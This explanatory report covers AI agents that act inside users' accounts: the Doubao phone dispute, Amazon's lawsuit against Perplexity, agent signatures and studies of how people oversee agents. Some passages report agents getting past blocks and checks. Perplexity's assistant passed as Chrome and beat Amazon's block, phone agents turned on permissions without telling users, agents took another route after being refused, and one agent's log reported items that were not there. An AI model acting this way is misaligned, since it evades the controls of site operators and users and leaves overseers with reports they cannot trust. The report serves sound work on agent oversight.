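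According to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), Perplexity's browser, Comet, stores the user's Amazon cookie on the user's computer, as Chrome and Firefox do, and its assistant works on pages that the browser has already fetched.

Browsers also send a line of text, the user-agent string, that names the browser, but nobody checks whether it is true. Educated Guesswork explains that websites used these strings to withhold features from unfamiliar browsers, so browser makers began to imitate each other's strings. Chrome's string includes the names Mozilla and Safari as well as Chrome.

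An agent in the user's session makes fraud checks less reliable because it may work faster than the customer usually does or take a different route through the pages. A bank that blocks such sessions will lock out honest customers, but one that allows them may also let through a trojan that behaves similarly.

Liability is also harder to settle when a service cannot tell an agent from its user. If a firm's agent pays 4,200 euros into the wrong account, the firm would need evidence beyond the bank's log, such as the agent maker's records, to show that software chose the recipient. The bank could still reply that the firm had given the software access.

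Revoking access is awkward too. The bank can end the session, but that logs the bookkeeper out as well. The firm can change its password, which may cut off other software it wants to keep. Some users may not know there is anything to revoke. Sacks reports on a Chinese study of six smartphones with AI agents, which found that agents switched on accessibility permissions without telling the user. Some phones switched the permissions off after the task, but others left them on after the agent had ordered a taxi.

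### The Doubao phone

The Nubia M153, made by the Chinese company ZTE, went on sale on 1 December 2025 with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in. It cost 3,499 yuan (about $495), and only developers and people in the industry could buy it, according to Lv, Li and Zheng in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. The owner could ask aloud for a booking or an order, and the assistant would move between apps to arrange it.

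ZTE gave ByteDance's Doubao assistant a system permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which phone makers normally reserve for their own components. The permission let Doubao simulate taps in any app, so ByteDance didn't need an API from the app's owner. App store rules like Google's restrict ordinary apps, but Sacks found no rule that stops manufacturers from giving this permission to an AI agent.

Within two days, users complained that when the assistant tried to run WeChat, the app logged them out with a message about an abnormal login environment. In their apps, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to disable the assistant before continuing. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay also blocked it. The OECD's *ByteDance AI Smartphone Triggers App Restrictions and User Harms in China* also lists account suspensions and app crashes, though its summary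 is AI-generated.

WeChat denied taking any specific action and suggested that users had triggered its existing security checks. This is plausible, because a system designed to catch bots could easily catch Doubao unintentionally. Either way, phone owners who had given the assistant permission still lost access to WeChat.

The main security objection was that banks couldn't distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's. A criminal who hijacked the assistant could then give the bank orders that looked like the customer's. Critics called the assistant a "burglar" with "god's fingertips". There was also a privacy complaint, from a widely shared video in which a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to the same Doubao account.

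According to Lv and colleagues, Doubao's team replied that no hacking was involved and that the assistant needed users' authorisation and left payments and identity checks to them. The team also said that it did not store screen content in the cloud for training. An industry expert quoted in the Chinese press said that the phone uploaded a screen image for each step of tasks that needed planning, but that the server did not keep the images. ByteDance had nevertheless restricted the assistant in finance, rewards and gaming by 19 December, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025).

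The phone's defenders suspected that the apps were protecting their traffic. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said Doubao had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security firm Knownsec, called the dispute a struggle over private data, which internet companies consider their lifeline.

Some evidence supports this. Sacks mentions reports that WeChat may have blocked Huawei's assistant, which had none of Doubao's notoriety, from starting calls weeks earlier. Alipay runs its own portal through which agents can order food or use financial services. But the two banks also objected, and they have much less advertising to lose than a shopping app. The apps probably had both motives for blocking the assistant.

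### Guessing from behaviour

Experts disagreed about how easily the assistant could be detected. Sacks reports that the banks found it impossible to tell the agent's actions from the user's. Yeoh Chai Yeow, a cybersecurity specialist at Singapore Polytechnic, says that Doubao's simulated taps leave detectable patterns, which apps classify as bot activity.

An app may be able to detect that an assistant is active on the phone, as the banks' warnings suggest, without being able to identify which taps the assistant made. It may also detect that a session looks automated without being able to establish whether the assistant made any particular payment.

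Even a good detector wrongly flags many people when most visitors are people. Suppose a bank has a million sessions a day and agents run 2% of them. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people would flag 19,000 agents and 9,800 people, so about a third of the flagged sessions would belong to people. If the bank blocked every flagged session, it would lock out thousands of customers a day. Disabled people who use switches or voice control might be among the most likely to be flagged, because their assistive software generates taps for them, as an agent does.

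The detector would also miss 1,000 agents, and a maker could change its agent's behaviour at any time. Such a guess may justify an extra question before a large payment, but it's a poor basis for deciding later who was responsible for the payment.

### What China's companies and standards bodies proposed

On the day the phone went on sale, a Chinese standards group, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published guidelines on how agents should interact with other software. Under the guidelines, an agent must not simulate a user's behaviour to get past an app's verification. The group suggests dual authorisation, in which both the user and the app agree to the agent's access, but Lv and colleagues note that this will take time to set up.

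Chinese regulators had not settled the matter by March 2026. Industry contacts told Sacks that officials were watching how people used the phone before deciding how to intervene. A financial technology alliance had published preliminary guidelines for agents in finance, with examples of how banks were using agents.

Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University proposed standards, possibly mandatory, under which an agent would detect risky actions, such as money transfers, and return control to the user. This would help with payments even if the bank could not recognise the agent, but the bank would have to trust the agent to notice the risk and stop. Others wanted competition law to prevent an assistant from steering users to its maker's own shop. Under such a rule, ByteDance's assistant Doubao could not send shoppers to Douyin, which ByteDance also owns.

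Phone makers have taken different approaches. Samsung's Galaxy S26 mainly uses APIs that about 200 leading apps have opened to it, and Samsung was developing screen control as a fallback. ByteDance was still looking for more manufacturers, including Lenovo and Vivo, to build its assistant into their phones.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the clearest legal test so far of whether an agent must identify itself. According to Kaba's letter for Amazon, the dispute began in November 2024, before Comet existed, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, which made returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's assistant working inside customers' own accounts, in a browser that identified itself as Chrome. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version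 that bypassed the block.

Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves, and it defends the rule on security grounds. Perplexity argues that an agent inherits the permissions of the user who sent it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction*. Perplexity compared its assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity had itself likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

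Educated Guesswork expresses some sympathy for Comet's use of Chrome's name, since a new browser that announces itself may get a worse version of many websites. But that doesn't explain why Perplexity should conceal when the assistant is in control. A simpler explanation is that the assistant would have lost access to Amazon's store if Perplexity had identified it. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity then declined to add an identifying string that would have let Amazon block the assistant.

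Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered the company to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes the judge's finding that Comet entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this reasoning, a customer cannot give an agent access to an account without Amazon's agreement. An appeals court suspended the order about a week later, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported.

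The same court cancelled the order on 4 August. It treated the user as the one who accesses Amazon, because the anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access and the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make criminals of customers who used an AI browser. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

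The judges did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. McCarthy notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that they also left open whether Perplexity could be otherwise liable for the assistant's actions. The judges said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray point to hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles and won an important ruling under the same anti-hacking law. A court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

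The ruling may also move the legal risk to Perplexity's users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue them, since they access the site and have agreed to its terms. He worries that people could run into legal trouble if they don't check whether each website allows their software, but he also thinks a website that has clearly refused agents has some claim to the law's support.

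Amazon has turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depended on how Comet's parts communicate, so a false description of this to the judges could matter a great deal. The case is back in the district court.

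Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Muse's users saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was breaking conditions that Amazon's customers had accepted. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. Constantin doesn't explain how Amazon recognised Muse, but Amazon evidently can detect some agents that don't identify themselves. It also detected Comet in 2025, though it complained of having to repeat the detection work each time Perplexity changed the browser.

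### How banks dealt with the same problem

Banks have much longer experience with software that logs in as the customer. Budgeting apps and lenders used to ask customers for their online banking passwords, log in and copy the figures from the pages, a practice called screen scraping. The app could see everything the customer could see, and the bank couldn't easily tell the app from the customer. A redesigned page could stop the app from working. A customer who wanted to be sure of stopping one app had to change the password, which also cut off every other app that used it.

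The European Union changed this with its second Payment Services Directive, which applied from January 2018, and with technical rules that applied from September 2019. A company that wants to read customers' accounts or start payments must register with a national regulator or obtain a licence, and must identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate. If the customer consents, the bank must give the company access and cannot require a contract first. The bank may refuse only for objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access, and must report the refusal to its regulator.

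These rules did not force every bank to build an API. A bank could instead let registered companies use its ordinary customer pages, provided that they identified themselves. An agent could therefore identify itself while still using the screen, which weakens the case for APIs.

When a bank can identify who is connecting, it can enforce limits that it could hardly enforce against anonymous logins. A budgeting app, for example, may fetch account data up to four times a day without the customer being present. Identification also makes liability clearer. If a customer reports an unauthorised payment that a registered company started, the bank normally refunds the customer first. The company must then compensate the bank if the company was responsible, and it has to prove that its part of the process worked properly.

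The change also had drawbacks. The European rules cover payment accounts, so an app may lose access to information about savings or a mortgage that the customer sees on the same web page. Banks have little reason to make a competitor's app easy to use, and some added unnecessary steps for customers who used other companies' apps. In 2020 the European Banking Authority told national regulators to have such obstacles removed.

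While moving companies away from banks' customer pages, European lawmakers kept those pages as a backup for when a bank's API fails. The rules presume an outage when the API leaves five requests in a row unanswered for 30 seconds each. The company may then use the customer pages, still identifying itself, unless the regulator has excused the bank from offering this fallback.

It is hard to say how much fraud the move prevented, because the same European rules also introduced stronger login checks for customers, usually with a second factor such as a code or a fingerprint. Fraud may have fallen because of those checks, because companies stopped collecting passwords, or for unrelated reasons. The best argument for the API is the more modest one that thieves cannot steal passwords from a company that never receives them.

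In the United States, Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not finish a rule implementing it until October 2024. That rule required banks to offer authorised companies an interface free of charge, starting with the largest banks in April 2026. The interface could not rely on customers' passwords and had to respond properly to at least 99.5% of requests. A company's permission would lapse after a year unless the customer renewed it.

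Banks sued immediately. In 2025 the Bureau, under new leadership, asked the court to strike down its own rule, then decided to rewrite it instead. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the Bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it, which left access largely to private agreements.

Those agreements now include fees. JPMorgan Chase told data companies in July 2025 that it would charge for access, and by November it had deals covering more than 95% of their requests. It complained that the companies had made nearly 1.9 billion requests in June, only 13% of them prompted by customers, according to an internal memo reported by CNBC. A bank can calculate that share only if it can tell which requests customers prompted. The figure supports JPMorgan's complaint about unnecessary traffic, but the fees also support the warning by defenders of the screen view that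 an API's owner can charge for its use.

In Europe, registered companies such as budgeting apps must identify themselves to banks, and the banks must let them in. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves but also wants to remain free to refuse them. If Amazon had owed Perplexity the same kind of access, Perplexity would have had much less reason to hide its assistant.

### Agents that sign their requests

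An agent can identify itself more reliably than with a user-agent string, which anyone can copy. Several companies use a 2024 internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures for this, in a scheme known as Web Bot Auth. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a known web address.
2. Before sending a request, the operator's software uses the secret key to sign parts of it, including the name of the website and an expiry time.
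3. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website knows which operator sent the request, and can admit it, limit it or turn it away.

Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. A signature made for one shop won't work at another, and signatures expire. OpenAI began signing requests from ChatGPT's agent in 2025, and Amazon's cloud division started offering signatures to customers who run browser agents on its servers. Visa used the same standard to build a scheme for shopping agents.

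Signatures help a website admit agents it trusts and block signed agents it doesn't want. But a website can learn almost nothing from a missing signature, because the visitor may be a person, an agent whose maker prefers not to sign, or a trojan. Blocking every unsigned visitor would also shut out ordinary customers.

Signing is also easier for an agent on its maker's servers than for one in the user's own browser, like Comet's. If the secret key is on the user's computer, the user or a piece of malware may be able to copy it and sign other requests. If the maker keeps the key, the browser has to request a signature from the maker before it contacts the website. This is possible, but the maker then has to rely on the browser's report that the agent is doing the clicking.

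Even a perfect signature identifies only the agent's operator. It doesn't prove that the bookkeeper asked for the payment, and a hijacked agent would sign a payment to a thief just as it would sign one to the timber supplier. The European certificate has a similar limit, so the bank there still has the customer approve most payments directly.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to supply the missing evidence with a purchase record that the user signs. For the timber invoice, such a record could show that the bookkeeper had approved paying that supplier 4,200 euros. It would be good evidence only if the agent could not sign for the bookkeeper.

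## Whether structured APIs give better limits and records

Even if a bank can tell that an agent sent a payment order, it doesn't know whether the firm wanted that payment. A structured API should help, because the bank can limit what the agent's credential permits and log each operation by name. Experiments support only part of this argument, because agents often fail when an API offers too few operations, and supervisors miss many mistakes whether they watch the screen or read a list of steps.

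### The timber invoice by both routes

Suppose the furniture maker's bank offers a payments API. The bookkeeper gives the agent a credential that permits payments only to suppliers on the firm's list, up to 5,000 euros in total, for one hour. The agent reads the invoice and sends one request to pay the timber supplier 4,200 euros. The bank accepts the request and logs the time, the agent's name, the operation ("create payment"), the supplier, the amount and the invoice number.

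If a forged invoice contains a thief's account number, the bank refuses the payment because that account isn't on the list. It also refuses to pay the real invoice twice, because the total of 8,400 euros would exceed the 5,000-euro limit. Nobody has to watch for either problem. But the agent could still pay 4,020 euros instead of 4,200, or pay the wrong supplier on the list. At worst, the firm would send 5,000 euros to companies it already deals with.

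In the bookkeeper's browser session, the agent could send the firm's whole balance to a stranger unless the bank's ordinary rules prevent it. The harness records about fifteen actions, such as typing "4200" and clicking at (512, 742), along with some screenshots. The coordinates don't identify the payee, so a reviewer has to read the screenshot of the bank's summary page. That screenshot may not exist if the agent sent several actions in one turn.

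| What the firm wants to do | API with the limited credential | Logged-in browser session |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an unknown payee | The bank refuses automatically | Someone has to stop the agent before it confirms |
| Refuse a second payment | The total limit blocks it | The agent or a supervisor has to notice the first one |
| Cut off the agent | The credential expires, or the firm cancels it | The bookkeeper has to log out too |
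| Find out who acted | The log names the agent | The log may name only the bookkeeper |
| Find out what the agent paid | The log gives payee and amount | The bank's list of payments does too |
| Find out what else it read or changed | The log lists each request | Someone has to go through the screenshots |

The API's record of the payment itself is only slightly better, because the bank lists the payee and amount either way. The API helps more with identifying who acted and what else the agent did. Neither record shows why the agent chose that amount, so the firm would also need to keep the invoice and the agent's written reasoning.

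The example assumes that the bank offers such a credential. Ping Identity's *Computer-Using Agents (CUAs)* draws much the same contrast in general terms, between precise permissions through an API and broad access after login. But Ping Identity sells software for managing logins and permissions, and its page contains no measurements. Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft favour APIs for security and the screen for visibility, but their comparison is also an analysis, not an experiment.

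### The same tasks by API and by screen

In an early experiment, reported in *Beyond Browsing* (2024), an agent that called APIs was much more accurate than one that browsed, and it needed fewer steps. An agent that could do both took the most steps.

In later tests, results depend on how many operations the agent can call. Many of these tests use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which a program offers an AI model a list of tools, each with a name and defined inputs. *MCPWorld* (2025) ran the same tasks with the screen only, with MCP tools only, and with both. The tools-only agent did worst, although its success rate fell by 23% from simpler to more complex tasks, compared with 55% for the screen-only agent.

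In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, such as naming the tracks in an audio editor. Some agents could use only the screen, and others only a ready-made set of commands for each application. Both groups had the same goals, starting files and final checks. The best screen agent took about seven and a half minutes per task, and the best command agent about three, but the screen agent finished more tasks.

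Results for office software were more mixed. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, which companies use for IT support, software development and accounts. One worked in a browser, another had MCP tools, and the third could write any API request from a command line. The paper also tested an agent with both a browser and a command line.

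| Experiment | Screen only | Ready-made tools or commands | Any API request | Screen and a programmatic route |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *MCPWorld* | 70.7% | 53.2% | not tested | 75.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, best agents | 59.1% | 48.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Bechard and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | 39.2% | 78.7% | 81.4% |

The tasks differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The middle row understates the difference because the best command agent used a newer model. When GPT-5.4 did the tasks both ways, it finished 59.1% of them through the screen and 24.3% with commands.

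Missing operations explain much of the poor performance. The commands in Zhou and colleagues' experiment could meet only 37.6% of the conditions in the final checks. After the researchers used those checks to repair the commands, the best command agent's score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They describe the higher score as an upper bound because they had fitted the commands to the test.

The two kinds of agent also failed for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs of each kind. Missing or faulty commands caused 94% of the command agent's failures. The screen agent failed in 61% of its runs because it carried out the steps badly or stopped too soon, and in 39% because it couldn't find the right control. Written instructions for each step barely improved its success rate, from 59.7% to 60.2% on 176 tasks, but they reduced the time it took by a fifth.

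Bechard and colleagues found similar gaps in the MCP tools. The agent had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, such as ordering an item from a catalogue. Even on the 444 tasks that all three kinds of agent could in principle do, the MCP agent with Opus 4.6 finished 60.0%, while the browser agent finished 78.7%. Some tools accepted only a few of the fields that the underlying API did. When the researchers replaced all the tools with a single one that could send any request, most of the performance gap disappeared.

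The narrow operations that are easiest to limit and log gave the worst results, which complicates the case for APIs. An agent that could send any API request did about as well as one using a browser, and with Opus 4.6 it cost $1.22 per task, compared with $3.97 for the browser agent. But it could also reach everything its credential allowed. Bechard and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the credential instead of the list of tools, for instance by giving a read-only credential to an agent that only looks things up. They ran no attacks and did not test whether such limits would be enough, but they found that unintended changes were rare with either the API or the browser.

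These experiments show which agents finish more work. They don't show whether an API makes that work easier to oversee, because none of them gave supervisors both kinds of record and counted how many errors the supervisors found.

### Agents that mix routes

Many agents can choose which interface to use for each part of a job. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can tap through a phone's apps, run commands on the phone or call tools for jobs such as web search and email. It uses a command or tool when a reliable one is available, and otherwise delegates a limited task to be done through the screen.

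PhoneHarness completed 75.0% of 124 phone tasks, while Seed2.0-Pro, the model it was built on, completed 62.1% without it. They averaged 23 and 24 steps. PhoneHarness gained most on tasks that combined the phone with other tools, completing 74.3% compared with 28.6%. For tasks such as changing the phone's settings, it needed 8 steps instead of 15.

The screen was still better for tasks within a single app, where Seed2.0-Pro alone finished 76.7% and PhoneHarness finished 63.3%. On tasks that moved between apps, both finished 65.5%, but PhoneHarness took more steps.

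When an agent uses both tool calls and screen actions, the record needs to cover both. PhoneHarness keeps a main log of tool calls and their results, and a separate log of screenshots and taps for each job on the screen. Together, the logs let a reviewer tell whether the agent chose the wrong tool, gave a vague instruction for the screen job, or finished tapping without checking the result. The design is sensible, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it helped people find mistakes more easily.

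In 30 exploratory safety tasks, the system refused 80% to 90% of dangerous actions, depending on which models it combined. It didn't refuse the other 10% to 20%, so even when an agent has better tools, someone still needs to limit what it may do with them.

Watching the screen is also less informative when an agent uses both the screen and commands. *WeaveBench* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to change 12 desktop settings. The agent changed two through the screen, decided that more clicking would be wasteful, and changed the other ten by command. It then checked the screen changes with commands and the command changes on the screen. Someone watching for clicks might have missed most of the changes, even though the agent worked carefully.

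The same problem affects API logs. Zhang and colleagues imagine a bank that checks a loan applicant's credit score through an API and then updates the customer's record through the screen, because no API exists for that step. The API's log would not show that an agent had made the update.

### Whether supervisors notice errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a computer-use agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, and those in at least the first two worked for a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, shows its user a live browser, a written list of its steps and a series of screenshots.

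In one task, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

Another participant was ordering food. The agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser contained only two. An agent's log can be wrong in this way because it is the agent's own account of what it did. The line in the bank's log is stronger evidence because the bank writes it after processing the payment.

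The researchers then tested three ways of summarising a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the three, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. For the invoice, displaying "account number matches the supplier's record: not checked" would probably help more than listing fifteen plausible clicks.

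For the last study, the researchers built a new display based on the checklist. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A small improvement in accuracy would be hard to detect with 12 people, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason to be wary of displays that only look thorough.

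Live supervision had better results in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested pages designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they were supervising an agent. They often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, even if they had not identified the trick. However, eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live page, and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly.

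This supports the screen view, but only if someone watches. *Waypoint* (2026) cites interviews with experienced software developers, who rarely monitored their agents live. Some treated the agent's plan as a stand-in for the finished work, assuming the agent had followed it. *Waypoint* also points out that a list of planned steps doesn't show which steps rest on guesses.

People also miss errors in work that an agent does without a screen. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such mistakes (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result as 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

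Seeing an obvious error made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a task with a visible error came just before one with a hidden error, they fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a bookkeeper who has just approved 50 correct payments is probably less alert to a wrong one.

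In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often participants used AI agents made no clear difference.

### Approving actions one by one

People can also supervise an agent by having it ask before each important action, but they get tired of being asked. In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants admitted choosing "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts, and only three read them carefully.

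*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that gaps in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports about how agents handle files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both.

People approve many actions they should refuse, even in an experiment, where they have reason to pay attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided at each prompt approved 96 of the 238 actions (40%) that went beyond what the task needed. In the initial sample of 94 people, rules that other participants wrote for the agent in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than prompts did.

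That result matters for the API view because somebody has to set the limits on a credential. If the bookkeeper allows payments to "any supplier" up to 50,000 euros to avoid trouble later, the API will enforce only that broad limit. A bank could help by suggesting narrower ones. With the redesigned prompts in *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited permissions 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. One such limit allowed email only to addresses at one company.

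Prompts could also give people better information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, recommends that a prompt state whether the user can undo the action and warn more strongly when recovery would be difficult. For the invoice, a useful prompt would be "Pay the timber supplier 4,200 euros; you may not be able to reverse this". Software can copy the payee and amount into this prompt directly from an API request, but not from a click.

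The agent may still do something other than what the user approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on this problem, which its discoverer calls approval laundering. Whoever carries out the payment therefore needs to check that it matches the approval.

### Where APIs fall short

An API's reply can also be wrong. Bechard and colleagues describe a ServiceNow function that lets an administrator act as another user. When an agent called what appeared to be the right operation, the server returned its standard success code, but nothing happened because the function also depended on browser cookies. The browser agent did the job in two clicks. An agent that trusted the API's reply would have reported success, and the log would have shown the same.

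Some operations also do something other than what their names suggest. In ERPNext, a setting that appeared to require a sales order for each invoice did the opposite and allowed invoices without one. Typed inputs would not prevent this mistake, because the value is valid. The agent can learn what the setting really does only by reading good documentation or checking the result.

MCP adds some weaknesses of its own. Zhu and Wang cite research which found that leaving forbidden tools off the list a server displays isn't enough to restrict an agent, because a program may be able to call unlisted tools. So the server has to check permission at every call. MCP's rules let a server request permission for a particular operation, but they don't establish whether a tool call has the same effect as a click or a typed command.

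Narrow tools can also lead an agent to use less visible methods. In 12 ServiceNow tasks, Bechard and colleagues' MCP agent had no tool for the data it needed, so it got the data by misusing a more powerful tool. This was harder to audit than an ordinary request. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another method after someone denies them permission. This is useful if the first method was merely inconvenient, but a user who objected to the action itself will see it as overreach.

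The agent may also go back to using the screen. When Bechard and colleagues gave an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 both a browser and direct API access, 82% of its tool calls on the ServiceNow tasks went through the browser, although it was instructed to prefer the API for work with data. They advise software companies to make everything a user can do on the screen available through the API. That would remove one reason for agents to switch to the screen, but many companies have commercial reasons not to.

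### Placing the check at the effect

Suppose the bookkeeper gives the agent the limited credential but also leaves it access to the logged-in browser. The API rejects a payment to a new supplier, so the agent, perhaps trying to help, opens the bank's website and pays there. The API's limit achieves very little if the agent can make the same payment through the browser.

The solution that Zhu and Wang proposed in October 2026 is to put the check at the last point that every route passes through. For a payment, that point is the bank's payment system. Their method has five main steps:

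1. The operator lists every route that can cause a given effect, and confirms that all of them pass through the check.
2. When the agent wants to act, software translates the action into a common description of its effect and compares this with what the user has authorised, including when the authorisation expires.
3. If the action is allowed, the software issues a ticket that is good for one use on one route.
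4. Just before the action takes effect, the software checks everything again. If the supplier's account number has changed or the authorisation has expired, it refuses.
5. The software reports success only after receiving a matching receipt from the system that carried out the action.

Zhu and Wang require an agent that has a ticket for the API to apply for a new one if it switches to the screen, because the two routes may fill in missing details differently even if the actions look the same. If the receipt goes missing, the software reports that the outcome is unknown. The agent then cannot repeat the request by another route and pay the supplier twice.

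The check also covers the agent's earlier actions, because steps that are each permitted can leak data when combined. Once an agent has read a confidential file, it needs separate permission to send the contents outside the company, whichever interfaces it uses.

Zhu and Wang tested a working model of this system with 12 kinds of action, including sending messages and granting access. The agent could attempt each action through five interfaces, making 60 routes in total. They wrote 1,732 scenarios and ran each through two versions of the software. All 3,464 runs ended as intended. The system allowed 960 actions, allowed another 192 after the agent applied for a new ticket, and refused 2,312.

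The researchers also worked out how simpler checks would have handled the same scenarios. A check on only one interface gave the right result in 33% of the scenarios. Applying one policy to every interface raised this to 83%. The remaining errors were 96 cases where the agent switched routes, 96 where something changed between approval and action, and 100 where permitted actions were harmful in combination. They chose how many scenarios of each kind to include, so the percentages don't predict how well these checks would work in a real company.

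The test is good evidence that the rules are consistent, but it did not involve an AI agent or real applications. Others cannot repeat it because Zhu and Wang have kept the code and scenarios private. More importantly, each simulated click reached the software with a full description of what it would do, so the test skipped the hardest part of checking an agent on the screen, which is working out from the page what a click will do.

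A bank could apply the method to its own payments, but the furniture maker could not apply it to its email, accounting and other software without help from the software makers. Secure-CUA would address a separate part of the problem by preventing strangers' text from redirecting an agent.

The method also does not establish that the user understood what they authorised. If the bookkeeper approves a payment of 4,200 euros to the wrong supplier, every check will pass and the bank will send the money.
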